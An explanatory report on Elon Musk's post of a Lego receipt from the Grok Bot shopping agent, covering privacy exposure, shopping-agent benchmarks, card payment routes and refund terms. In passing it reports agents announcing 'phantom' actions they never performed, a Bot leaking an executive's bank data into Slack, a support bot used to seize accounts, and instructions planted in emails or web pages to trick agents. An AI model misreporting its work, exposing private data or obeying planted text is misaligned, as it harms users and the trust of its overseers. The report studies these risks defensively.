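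Honan took some of the blame. He had linked his accounts so that each one helped to open the next, and he had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. Apple said its staff had not completely followed its policies. Honan doubted this because Apple's support staff had told him twice that the facts the hacker gave were enough. Wired also successfully repeated the trick on another account, which is strong evidence that the procedure was at fault rather than one careless employee.

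Both companies reacted within days. Amazon stopped letting callers change the card or email address on an account, according to MacRumors' *Apple Temporarily Halts Over-the-Phone iCloud Password Resets* (2012). Apple suspended password resets by phone and sent customers to its website, where they had to use another email address already on file or answer their security questions. International Business Times' *Apple and Amazon Phone Support Suspend Password Reset Service* reported that Apple promised stronger identity checks when phone resets resumed.

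Musk's screenshots showed a billing address and the last four digits of a card, the same two facts that Apple had accepted from Honan's hacker. This is not evidence that anyone could get into Musk's accounts the same way, because the companies changed those procedures fourteen years ago. The email address in the screenshots belonged to the Bot, so it gave strangers no lead to the accounts Musk uses himself.

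Support desks, some of which are now chatbots, can still be fooled. The technology blog Techdirt's page *bricks and minifigs* lists a June 2026 report from the computer-crime site Krebs on Security, headlined "Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts". If Enderman's chat was genuine, Lego's assistant at least discussed an order with somebody who hadn't placed it, which would merit Lego's attention even if the toys arrived on time.

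### Scam messages built on a real order

A scammer can also use a receipt to deceive the customer. Most scam emails about parcels are vague because the sender doesn't know what, if anything, the recipient has bought. A message that names the right five Lego sets, the exact total, the order number and the brand of card is much harder to dismiss. It would also arrive in the few days when the buyer is waiting for news of a delivery.

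Genuine messages from shops can make this sort of fraud easier. Lego's automated system occasionally cancels an order for security reasons, and Lego then emails the buyer a short explanation and suggests what to do next. The company advises customers to read the email carefully and follow its suggestions. That is reasonable advice for a real email, but a forger could imitate one. Someone who receives a worrying message about an order is safer ignoring its links and going directly to the shop's website to check the order.

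In Musk's case, a scam email would have gone to the Bot, and nobody reported a serious fraud attempt among the pranks it received. Still, the inbox was an unusual target because the agent reading it had a web browser and saved logins. A message that fooled the Bot might have led it to act before Musk saw the message.

### Unwanted and dangerous deliveries

A bank can replace a card in a few days, but moving to a new address is slow and expensive. The dangerous deliveries that Ginzburg warned of would threaten whoever opens the mail in Austin. That is probably not Musk, who says he doesn't live there.

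She also saw no sign of a concrete threat. Her article appeared on Sunday morning, only hours after the post and before a mailed parcel could have arrived, so it could hardly have reported a threat. But the articles that followed during the week described pranks on the order and the Bot's inbox, and none described a threat to anybody at the address.

The danger was therefore small, though the worst outcome would have been much worse than a cancelled toy order. If the address had already circulated, as Musk said, the post added to an existing danger. His security team presumably knows how to handle hostile mail, but couriers and neighbours may not.

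### Musk and an ordinary customer

Someone with 200 followers who posts the same receipt has a much smaller audience and may have no enemies, but is worse off than Musk in most other ways. The delivery address is usually their home, and they have no staff to open parcels sent there. The email address is usually their own, and may also be their username for their bank and several shops.

They would also have to clear up the damage by themselves. Honan spent an hour and a half on the phone to Apple while the hackers were in his accounts, partly because the representative had misheard his name and was looking at the account of a Mr Herman. Unlike most customers, Honan was a technology journalist who knew people to call and had a magazine to publish his complaint.

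Being unknown protects people less than they might hope. The people who hacked Honan had nothing against him and found him because they liked his username. A small audience can also include a former partner or a resentful colleague, who may already know the poster's date of birth and first school. Four digits and an order number could be the only other details such a person needs.

The exposure was mostly an embarrassment for Musk, and his staff bore most of what danger there was. The critics' alarm is more justified for his followers. He had posted the receipt to encourage others to shop the same way, and a follower who did so and posted the same kind of screenshots would have taken a bigger risk than he did.

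### What to cover before posting

The safest way to share a Lego order is to post a photograph of the sets themselves. Someone who wants to show that an agent placed the order can crop the screenshot to the names of the sets and the total, which would have served Musk's purpose just as well.

Anyone who posts more of the receipt should cover these details:

- the names of the buyer and the recipient, especially a child's
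- the delivery and billing addresses, including postcodes
- email addresses and phone numbers
- order and tracking numbers, and any barcode or QR code, which may contain the same numbers
- the card's brand and last four digits

A solid block of colour hides text better than a blur, which can leave it legible, as apparently happened in the copy of Musk's receipt that PCWPlus described. Saving the result as a new, flat image also helps, because some editing programs keep the original underneath. Every picture in the post needs the same treatment.

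Waiting to post until the parcel has arrived removes the risk that somebody will cancel or redirect it. It doesn't protect the address or the card digits, which stay the same long after delivery.

People who have already posted a receipt should delete it, even though copies may survive, and tell the shop that strangers have the order number. For the next few weeks, they should distrust any message that mentions the order. They should also turn on two-factor authentication, starting with their email account, because anyone who controls it can usually reset the passwords to their other accounts. Honan thought that two-factor authentication on his Google account might have prevented the whole attack.

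## What the demo proved about the agent

Musk's "as easy as that" meant that his followers could describe an errand in one sentence and leave the rest to the Bot, which is more than a receipt can support. The screenshots are good evidence that the Bot finished the errand but much weaker evidence that it did it well, because a receipt shows hardly anything about how the Bot researched and chose what to buy.

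### The order, step by step

The table splits the job into six steps, using reporters' descriptions of the screenshots.

| Step | What the screenshots show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The Bot bought Lego sets, as asked | The full wording of the request, and what the Bot took "young kids" to mean |
| Research | The Bot ended up at Lego's own shop | What it read, and whether it looked at reviews or other shops |
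| Choose | Five sets | Why those five, and what it passed over |
| Fill the basket | Lego accepted the order | How long it took, and how many attempts |
| Enter details | A name, two addresses and an email address that Lego's form accepted | Whether Musk helped |
| Pay | A charge to an American Express card | Whether Musk approved it |

Lego's confirmation page is the best evidence that the order went through, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a September test of shopping agents built on freely downloadable models, counted "phantom" actions, which an agent announces without carrying out. Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, had the highest rate, at 0.158. In Musk's demo, the thank-you page and the order number came from the shop rather than from the Bot's own report.

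Enderman's screenshots, as 凤凰网 described them, also fit the Bot's report that the order still stood. In them, Lego's assistant said only that it had passed his request to a specialist team, which would email the result.

Musk's post summarizes his request. The Bot apparently had information about which of his sons the sets were for, although the sentence he posted doesn't identify a child. Either his actual message included more detail, or the Bot used information from earlier conversations. The agent would have a harder job if a stranger typed the same sentence into a new account.

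The choice of sets is the hardest step to judge. No outlet named the five sets, so readers can't look up their age labels or list prices. Age matters because Lego's Star Wars range runs from simple sets marked 4+ to display models for adults. Only the child can judge whether the sets are fun, and the child hadn't received them yet.

Musk had promised a search for the best price, but an order from Lego's own shop doesn't show that the Bot made one. Before Austin's 8.25 per cent sales tax, the $241.34 total comes to $222.95. Five prices ending in 99 cents can add up to exactly that, and Lego usually prices its sets that way. The Bot therefore probably paid five ordinary shop prices, averaging about $45, plus tax and with no delivery charge. Some of the sets may still have been on sale, and another shop may have sold them for less.

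The screenshots also don't show whether Musk approved the payment, as גינזבורג pointed out. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a help page dated 23 November, a card saved with the Bot fills in at checkout without a separate approval, but an "Ask first" rule always stops a matching action. If the bank wants to verify the card, the Bot gives the user control of the computer. Musk may have pressed one button, several or none. The order would be real in each case, but how "easy" it was depends on how much he had to do himself.

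The missing record would matter more if something had gone wrong. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' websites rather than the agents that visit them, gives the example of an agent booking a resort on a fixed budget. The resort's page mentions a mandatory charge but not tax. The agent's own record is the only evidence of the terms it saw when it decided, so a later dispute may depend on that record. Musk's receipt shows what the Bot bought but not what it saw beforehand.

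SpaceXAI has since made part of this visible. *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, an independent guide, describes a change made on 27 October, sixteen days after the Lego post. Grok Bot now shows products on cards with a photograph, rating, price and shop, and a user can compare three or four before starting an order. A screenshot of those cards would have shown the public more of the agent's judgment than the receipt did, without revealing an address.

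### One success and the measured success rates

Musk chose which order to show, so his post could have looked the same if the Bot had failed twice that evening before it succeeded. Even if he had picked this order before knowing the result, one success in one attempt would rule out only success rates below 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Researchers have often tested agents on similar errands. In *ShopGym* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 72.7 per cent of its tasks on real online shops. It found an exactly specified product every time, but completed only 60.4 per cent of longer tasks with several steps and answered 11.1 per cent of questions about delivery policy. The last figure equals one success in nine, so some categories may include very few attempts. A competent agent would very probably have found five sets if Musk had named them, but his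 request was vaguer.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on vaguer requests. Du, Li and Zhang, who work at the online marketplace Shopee, wrote 662 tasks around real Amazon products. They split each shopper's needs among the opening request, a profile the agent had to look up, and answers it could get only by asking the right question. The agent then recommended one product, and passed if that was the target product or another that met every requirement. Tasks had ten requirements on average.

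Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first of the seven models with 57.1 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 47.0 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 with 46.4. Qwen3-30B-A3B came last with 19.5. The scoring is strict, since a real buyer might be happy with a product that meets nine requirements out of ten. Opus met 76.6 per cent of the individual requirements.

The models had particular trouble with needs that a shopper only hinted at. Their average accuracy was 51.8 per cent when the request contained at most one such hint, and 27.2 per cent when it contained three or more. Adding plainly stated needs did not have this effect. "Young kids" is such a hint, because Musk didn't give an age. The models also did worst on requirements that depended on other buyers' opinions, meeting between 33.7 and 67.4 per cent of them, often because they never found a relevant review. A request for the "most fun" sets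 depends on such opinions.

An agent can also complete a purchase but choose badly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and colleagues, used a mock shop that showed eight products at a time. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and added badges at random to measure how much each change affected the agent's choice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model made more than 3,700 choices.

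All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but a product's place on the page also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With the same model, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 2.9, enough to raise a 10 per cent chance to 24.3 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge raised the same 10 per cent chance to 42.6 per cent. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

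Wording had a smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, this raised the product's share of sales by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

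Lego decides the order in which its shop lists Star Wars sets and which ones get a badge. The five sets the Bot chose may have been the best for a small child, or just the ones near the top of the page.

More recent work makes position look less important. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models to data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people do and were less deterred by a low place in the list. Position affected their final choice mainly when the models were running at low reasoning effort. However, a poster by Besbes and colleagues, which names newer models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, still reports position effects that vary from model to model.

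A wider search can make the result worse. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. When the restaurant search returned a hundred results instead of three, the value customers got from their purchases, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test, the agents took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. These results are more relevant to a search of the whole web than to an order from a single shop.

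None of these figures measures Grok Bot, and the models behind most of them were old by October 2026. Opus 4.6 has the top score in *EComAgentBench*, but Opus 5.5 appeared in SpaceXAI's documentation by November. A current agent would probably do better, perhaps much better. Musk's agent also spent real money at a real checkout, whereas *EComAgentBench* ends with a recommendation and the Besbes and Microsoft shops are simulations. His post is decent evidence that Grok Bot can get through Lego's checkout, but it provides almost no evidence that the agent shops well.

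### Whose error the exposure was

The exposure was Musk's error, since nothing reported shows Grok Bot publishing any details of the Lego order. According to xAI, by late November some of the product's approval requests carried the warning "This shares your data outside this chat", but that warning applies to what the Bot is about to do and can't stop a user from taking a screenshot.

Musk, the user in this case, also runs the company that makes the agent. The distinction between user and product matters more for other customers, and an incident reported four days before the Lego post differed from this one.

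On 7 October, Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot had exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a technology executive, to his staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mac had connected the Bot to his bank account but hadn't posted the figures himself. Ancell traced the leak to the cloud computer that Mac's agents shared.

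Suppose a user has one Bot for household money and another that answers colleagues' questions in Slack. They have separate names and conversations, and *A deep dive into Grok Bot* explains that each also has its own screen. But they share one machine, so the second Bot can open a summary of the month's spending that the first saved, and it may be able to use the first Bot's signed-in bank session. A colleague could then ask an innocent question and get an answer that draws on the user's private accounts. Mac's leak probably happened in a similar way.

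The features that made this possible were new, and Mac's bank data was in Slack within two weeks of the first announcement. Grok Bot gained its link to bank, card and investment accounts in late September, and Musk promoted it on 26 September with the words "Grok @Bot can manage your finances", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Two days later, SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) announced Bots that a whole team can share and invite into a Slack channel.

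Most of the fault in Mac's case lies with the product, though he bears some of the blame for connecting his bank account to an agent that also worked among his staff. Cybernews, which published Ancell's article, added the line "He should've read the fine print." The fine print did include SpaceXAI's warning about separate Bots, at least by November. But a customer who gives two Bots different names and jobs will naturally assume that their data is kept separate. SpaceXAI designed the Bots to look separate but share a machine, and the Bot itself showed the data to other people.

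Anyone on X could see Musk's receipt, while Mac's figures reached his company. But bank balances and spending reveal far more about a person than a delivery address and four digits of a card number, and colleagues may be the people someone least wants to see that information.

### Agents that reveal more than a task needs

Mac's leak was unusually visible. An agent can also give private information to the shops it visits, and its user may never notice. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) measured this on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using invented shoppers whose messages mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. One shopper wanted affordable glucose test strips and had also mentioned a recent divorce, which the shop didn't need to know about.

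The researchers ran 180 such tasks with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) on two agent systems, Browser-Use and AutoGen, for a total of 1,080 runs. Every combination of model and system gave away irrelevant details. An agent might type "recently divorced" into the search box, but it more often revealed such facts by what it clicked. With GPT-4o and Browser-Use on Amazon, there were 182 explicit disclosures in typed text and 905 in clicks and other actions. A filter that checks only what an agent types would miss most of these disclosures. Another AI model did the counting, so the totals may not be exact.

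By this standard, Grok Bot's order form had no apparent fault, because Lego needs a name, an address and a card to sell and deliver a toy. What the Bot clicked on beforehand is unknown. An earlier SpaceXAI product has a poor record on this. In July, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in one test of a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary. Musk promised to delete all user data the company had received this way.

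### Masking details by default

SpaceXAI could still have made Musk's mistake harder to make. The Bot could have written "your usual address" in its message and hidden the order number until he tapped it. It could also have blurred the same details in the picture of Lego's confirmation page. The product already hides passwords from the AI model in much the same way.

The argument against hiding an address is that the user needs to check it. This order had separate delivery and billing addresses, and an agent that mixed them up would send the parcel to the wrong place, with little time to fix the mistake. Hiding the details until the user taps would mostly answer this objection, because the user could still check them, and it would keep them out of casual screenshots. It wouldn't stop someone who is happy to show everything, and Musk left his post up after people had told him what was in it.

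The masking should also be built into the software, not given to the model as an instruction. When Roh and colleagues told an agent to be careful and avoid irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per cent. They tested only 13 invented shoppers this way, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent saw them worked better. On one group of Amazon tasks, success rose from about 82 to 100 per cent, although the agent itself reported whether it had succeeded.

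Masking would have done little to protect Shane Mac's privacy. The private information was his balances and spending, and a Bot that can read them can also repeat them in its own words. He needed the Bot in his company's Slack to have no access to his bank account.

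## How the agent pays, and who bears a loss

It is easy to keep an agent away from a user's money unless the agent has to buy something. On 10 October, Musk recommended the most direct way to pay, which is to show the Bot the card. His critics thought this was reckless, and a safer method was probably already available.

### The card photograph and the replies

Landymore quoted Musk's advice to "just take a picture of your credit card, drop it in the chat". Musk did not mention a spending limit, an approval step or what would happen to the photograph.

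Thibault Sottiaux, an executive at OpenAI, which competes with SpaceXAI, replied that in that case he might as well leave his card right there, and attached a picture of one. 凤凰网 explained that the card was a prop with his own name and an invented brand, NOVA. The joke was a little unfair, since a message to an agent is not a public post. But a single photograph can reveal everything needed to spend with a card. American Express, for example, prints the security code on the front, next to the number.

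Neither the Community Note under Musk's post nor Matt Royer, the Democratic strategist who ridiculed the plan, explained what could go wrong.

Someone who types a card number into a shop's form gives it to one shop for one purchase, but an agent that has read the number can type it into any form on any site. The agent also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, who can plant instructions there for it to follow. SpaceXAI has an automatic check called Auto Review, which does not count text from an email or a web page as a request from the user. But Auto Review relies on an AI model, and xAI advises users not to let it replace tighter limits on what a Bot can reach. Keeping the card number from the agent prevents planted instructions from tricking it into revealing the number.

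### Paying through Link

Link is a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe. It can give an agent a payment credential for one approved purchase without revealing the user's real card. Hill introduced the service for agents earlier in 2026 in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Stripe mentioned in an announcement about Muse, Meta's personal agent, that Link also "helps power payments for Grok Bot". Muse came out in September, so Grok Bot users could probably pay with Link before Musk gave his advice. IBTimes UK's 12 October article about that advice included "Stripe Link wallet" in its keywords.

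The user first saves a card in Link and gives the agent permission to use the wallet. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, in a copy from 13 October, then sets out five steps:

1. The agent inspects the shop's checkout to see which kinds of payment it takes.
2. It sends Link a spend request for a specific amount at a specific shop, with a description of at least 100 characters.
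3. The user reads the request on Link's website or phone app and approves or declines it. An unanswered request expires after 30 minutes.
4. The agent collects a credential that Link has made for that purchase.
5. It enters the credential at the checkout.

The credential the agent pays with depends on the shop. Some checkouts that run on Stripe accept a token, a code that stands in for the card and fills in the whole payment step. Shops that take payments directly from software can accept another kind of token. For an ordinary card form, Link issues a single-use card with its own number, expiry date and security code.

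### The $241.34 order by each route

If Musk had photographed his card, Grok Bot would have filled the basket and copied the card details from the picture into Lego's form. Lego would have charged $241.34 to his American Express card. The photograph would have stayed in the conversation, which the Bot stores in the cloud. The model handling the task, possibly an outside supplier's, would also have processed the picture. The same card details would have worked for a $2,000 purchase at another shop the next day.

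With Link, the Bot would have requested 24,134 cents, since Link amounts are in the currency's smallest unit. The request would have named Lego as the seller and could have listed the five sets with their prices. Musk would have seen these details on his phone and approved the request. Link would then have provided a token, if Lego's checkout accepts one, or a single-use card. In Stripe's example, the card expires twelve hours after the agent makes the request.

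The sets probably cost $222.95 before tax. If the Bot had requested only that amount, it would have been $18.39 short of Lego's final total of $241.34. The Bot would then have had to raise the request, and Link requires a new approval for any increase.

| Who would see the real card number | Photograph in the chat | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot and the model running it | Yes | No, only a token or a single-use number |
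| The stored conversation | Yes | No |
| Lego's checkout | Yes | No |
| Stripe, as the owner of Link | No, unless it handles Lego's payments | Yes |
| American Express | Yes | Yes |

Link users therefore trust Stripe, whose business is storing card numbers, with their card details rather than trusting the agent. Link also limits how much the agent can spend if it makes a mistake or is tricked. The user has to approve each purchase, which seems well worth it for a $241 order. On this point the critics are right and Musk's advice was bad.

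Link has its own weaknesses. The agent writes the description that the user approves, so an agent that has misread the shop's page may repeat its mistake on the approval screen. A single-use card number can also leak. Stripe warns developers to have the agent save it straight to a file, because printing it on screen can leave a copy in the agent's transcripts. A thief who found it there could use it once at most. Only customers in the United States and Canada can use agent payments, so many of Musk's followers could not have chosen Link.

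The approval step may also change. At the launch, Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people decide when an agent could buy without asking.

Link would have protected few of the details Musk posted by mistake on 11 October. His receipt would still have shown his name, the two addresses and the order number. A single-use card would have made the last four digits harmless, because the card would no longer have worked.

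Neither route helps if the shop blocks the agent. 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026) reports that on 15 October a Grok Bot user posted a warning from Amazon that an unauthorized agent was violating the terms the user had accepted, and that the Bot could no longer open the site. Musk advised the user to buy elsewhere and suggested that perhaps "we" should start a competitor.

### Which route Musk used

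Landymore, like PCWPlus, took the Lego order as a demonstration of the photograph method, though Musk never said how he had paid.

The receipt shows an American Express card, which probably rules out a single-use card from Link but doesn't settle how the agent paid. If Link had issued a single-use card, the receipt would have shown that card, and the one in Stripe's sample is a Visa.

The receipt doesn't rule out a Link token, which charges the card saved in the wallet and might leave "American Express" on the receipt. The email address is weak evidence against a token, because when an agent uses one, the checkout brings up a saved card with the customer's email, and Musk's receipt had the Bot's. But shops often ask for a contact email address separately.

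The receipt would also have looked the same if Musk had taken over the Bot's computer and typed in the number himself. A photograph is still a guess, but it is the most likely explanation because he had recommended using one a day earlier, in the same exchange where he mentioned buying Lego.

### What SpaceXAI told users in October and in November

SpaceXAI's help page on approvals and security changed during the autumn. A copy from 23 October, twelve days after the Lego post, told users not to send a password or one-time code in ordinary chat and recommended requiring approval for purchases. It did not mention card numbers or photographs of cards.

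On the October page, xAI also told users that the Bot "should hand you control of the computer" for certain steps, including "payment confirmations". It didn't define that term, which may mean only the check that a bank sometimes requires before approving a payment. If it also covers the final click on the shop's "pay" button, a Bot that receives a photograph and completes the order alone is not working as xAI intended. Musk's advice broke no written rule in that version of the page, but it was hard to reconcile with the page's general caution. The copy dates from slightly after 10 October, so it can't prove what users could read that day.

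By 23 November the page had a section headed "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". Musk had told customers to do the opposite six weeks earlier. SpaceXAI now offered them two other places to put their card details.

Vault, which the October page did not mention, stores logins and cards. The Bot shows a Secure Form when it needs a secret. It can put a login from Vault, or anything typed into a Secure Form, onto a web page without the model seeing it. Cards saved in Vault get less protection. xAI says that in chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot "can see the number and security code" so that it can type them at checkout without asking each time.

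Moving a card from the chat to Vault takes it out of the conversation, but the agent can still see it. Grok Bot protects passwords better than card numbers, and SpaceXAI doesn't explain why the bot can't fill in both the same way. Vault is still better than a photograph because the user can delete the card from one known place.

For people who want to approve every payment, xAI recommends not saving the card. Instead, they can enter it in a Secure Form for every order and leave the box marked "Securely save to Bot's vault" unticked. This also keeps the number from the model. Of the methods on SpaceXAI's own page, this is the closest to Link, although the shop still receives the real number. Neither version of the page mentions Link.

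Meta's Muse asks its user to confirm each transaction unless the user has given it permanent permission, according to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026). Stripe's own announcement went further, describing an approval for every purchase.

### Which privacy policy applies

In both October and November, SpaceXAI told Grok Bot users that the product "uses Cursor authentication and account data settings" and referred them to Cursor's privacy policy. The Community Note, ynet and The Yeshiva World used the wrong rules. The note cited xAI's advice about prompts, and the other two summarized xAI's privacy policy, which covers the Grok chat app.

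The shopping agent's own documents consistently name Cursor, but the mistake was easy to make. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October, the day after the Lego post, cover Grok, Grokipedia and the company's "other services for individuals". Read alone, that phrase could include a shopping agent with Grok in its name.

If someone has sent a photograph of a card, changing a setting in the Grok app may not keep the picture out of AI training. They also can't opt out of storage, because Grok Bot has to keep data in the cloud and so doesn't support Cursor's Legacy Privacy Mode.

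The picture is also awkward to delete. Deleting a Bot removes its conversation from the product, but Cursor's terms determine how long copies stay on the company's servers. Any file the Bot saved on the shared computer may also remain. By November SpaceXAI was promising to remove all data within 30 days if users deleted their whole Cursor account. Asking the bank for a new card would be quicker and more certain.

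The Community Note was therefore right to discourage people from sending card details, though it cited the rules of another product. From November its writers could have cited Grok Bot's own help page, which is more explicit about payments.

### The promise to "make you whole"

On Thursday 15 October an X user described booking a flight with Grok Bot, saying that the airline's website was confusing and that the Bot had needed only a photograph of a credit card. Musk replied that this worked well and that "SpaceX will make you whole" if the Bot "makes a mistake with a purchase or leaks your card (never happened yet)". Eight days earlier, Ancell had reported a leak of Shane Mac's bank data, which did not involve a card number.

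Musk's promise to refund mistaken purchases by Grok was generous, and some reports exaggerated it. Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026) told Brazilian readers that refunds would come "immediately", but Musk had given no timetable. He also hadn't explained how to claim, what proof a customer would need, or whether there was an upper limit. RedUSERS reported that SpaceX had received questions about the promise and had not confirmed it.

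Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the customer bears the loss. In a copy from 24 November, customers are "solely responsible for charges" that result from actions they or the Bot's other users authorized or started. Another clause makes customers responsible for everything the Bot does, even if they neither intended nor authorized it. The exception is a loss that the provider directly causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake. The terms in that copy are undated, so the wording may have been different in October. But RedUSERS described the same division of responsibility on the day of the promise, and found nothing about reimbursement.

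If the Bot books a flight for the wrong day and the airline won't refund the ticket, Musk's promise would cover the loss on any normal reading, but the terms would leave the customer to pay. Mistakes are harder to judge when the request is vague. A buyer who asked for the "most fun" Lego sets would struggle to show that the Bot had made a mistake if a child was bored by one of them.

A leaked card might be treated differently from a bad purchase, because the terms do not change the provider's duties over personal data. American law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. That limit may not help with the Bot's own errors, because customers agree in the terms that they authorize whatever the Bot does within the access they have given it. A card company could reasonably treat a mistaken purchase by the Bot as authorized.

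Someone who followed Musk's advice would be in an especially weak position. The terms require customers to use Grok Bot in line with its documentation, which since at least November has told them to keep payment details out of the chat. The provider could argue that a customer who sent a photograph of those details had ignored the instructions. Musk made his promise in reply to a person who had sent such a photograph, so it directly conflicts with the documentation.

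The promise also came from a different company. Musk spoke for SpaceX, the parent, but the customer's contract is with the "Provider". The terms don't name the Provider, which is presumably Cursor for people who signed up there, and they create no contract with its affiliates. A lawyer might still argue that a chief executive's public offer binds his company, but a customer is unlikely to go to court over the price of a flight.

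Musk put the promise in writing only in a post on X. It isn't in the Grok Bot terms as they stood on 24 November or in the help page as of 23 November. The answers SpaceXAI updated on 12 November include an entry on refunds, but it covers subscriptions and usage fees, not the Bot's purchases. SpaceXAI had more than a month to add the promise to its documents, and revised them at least twice in that time without doing so. Until it does, customers should treat the promise as goodwill that SpaceX may or may not honour.

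Musk's promise, even if read generously, would not cover details that users post themselves. He offered to pay when the Bot buys the wrong thing or leaks a card, and in his own case it had done neither. A follower who posted a similar receipt and then lost money to a scammer would have no claim under the promise or the terms, and would have to ask the bank or the shop for help.
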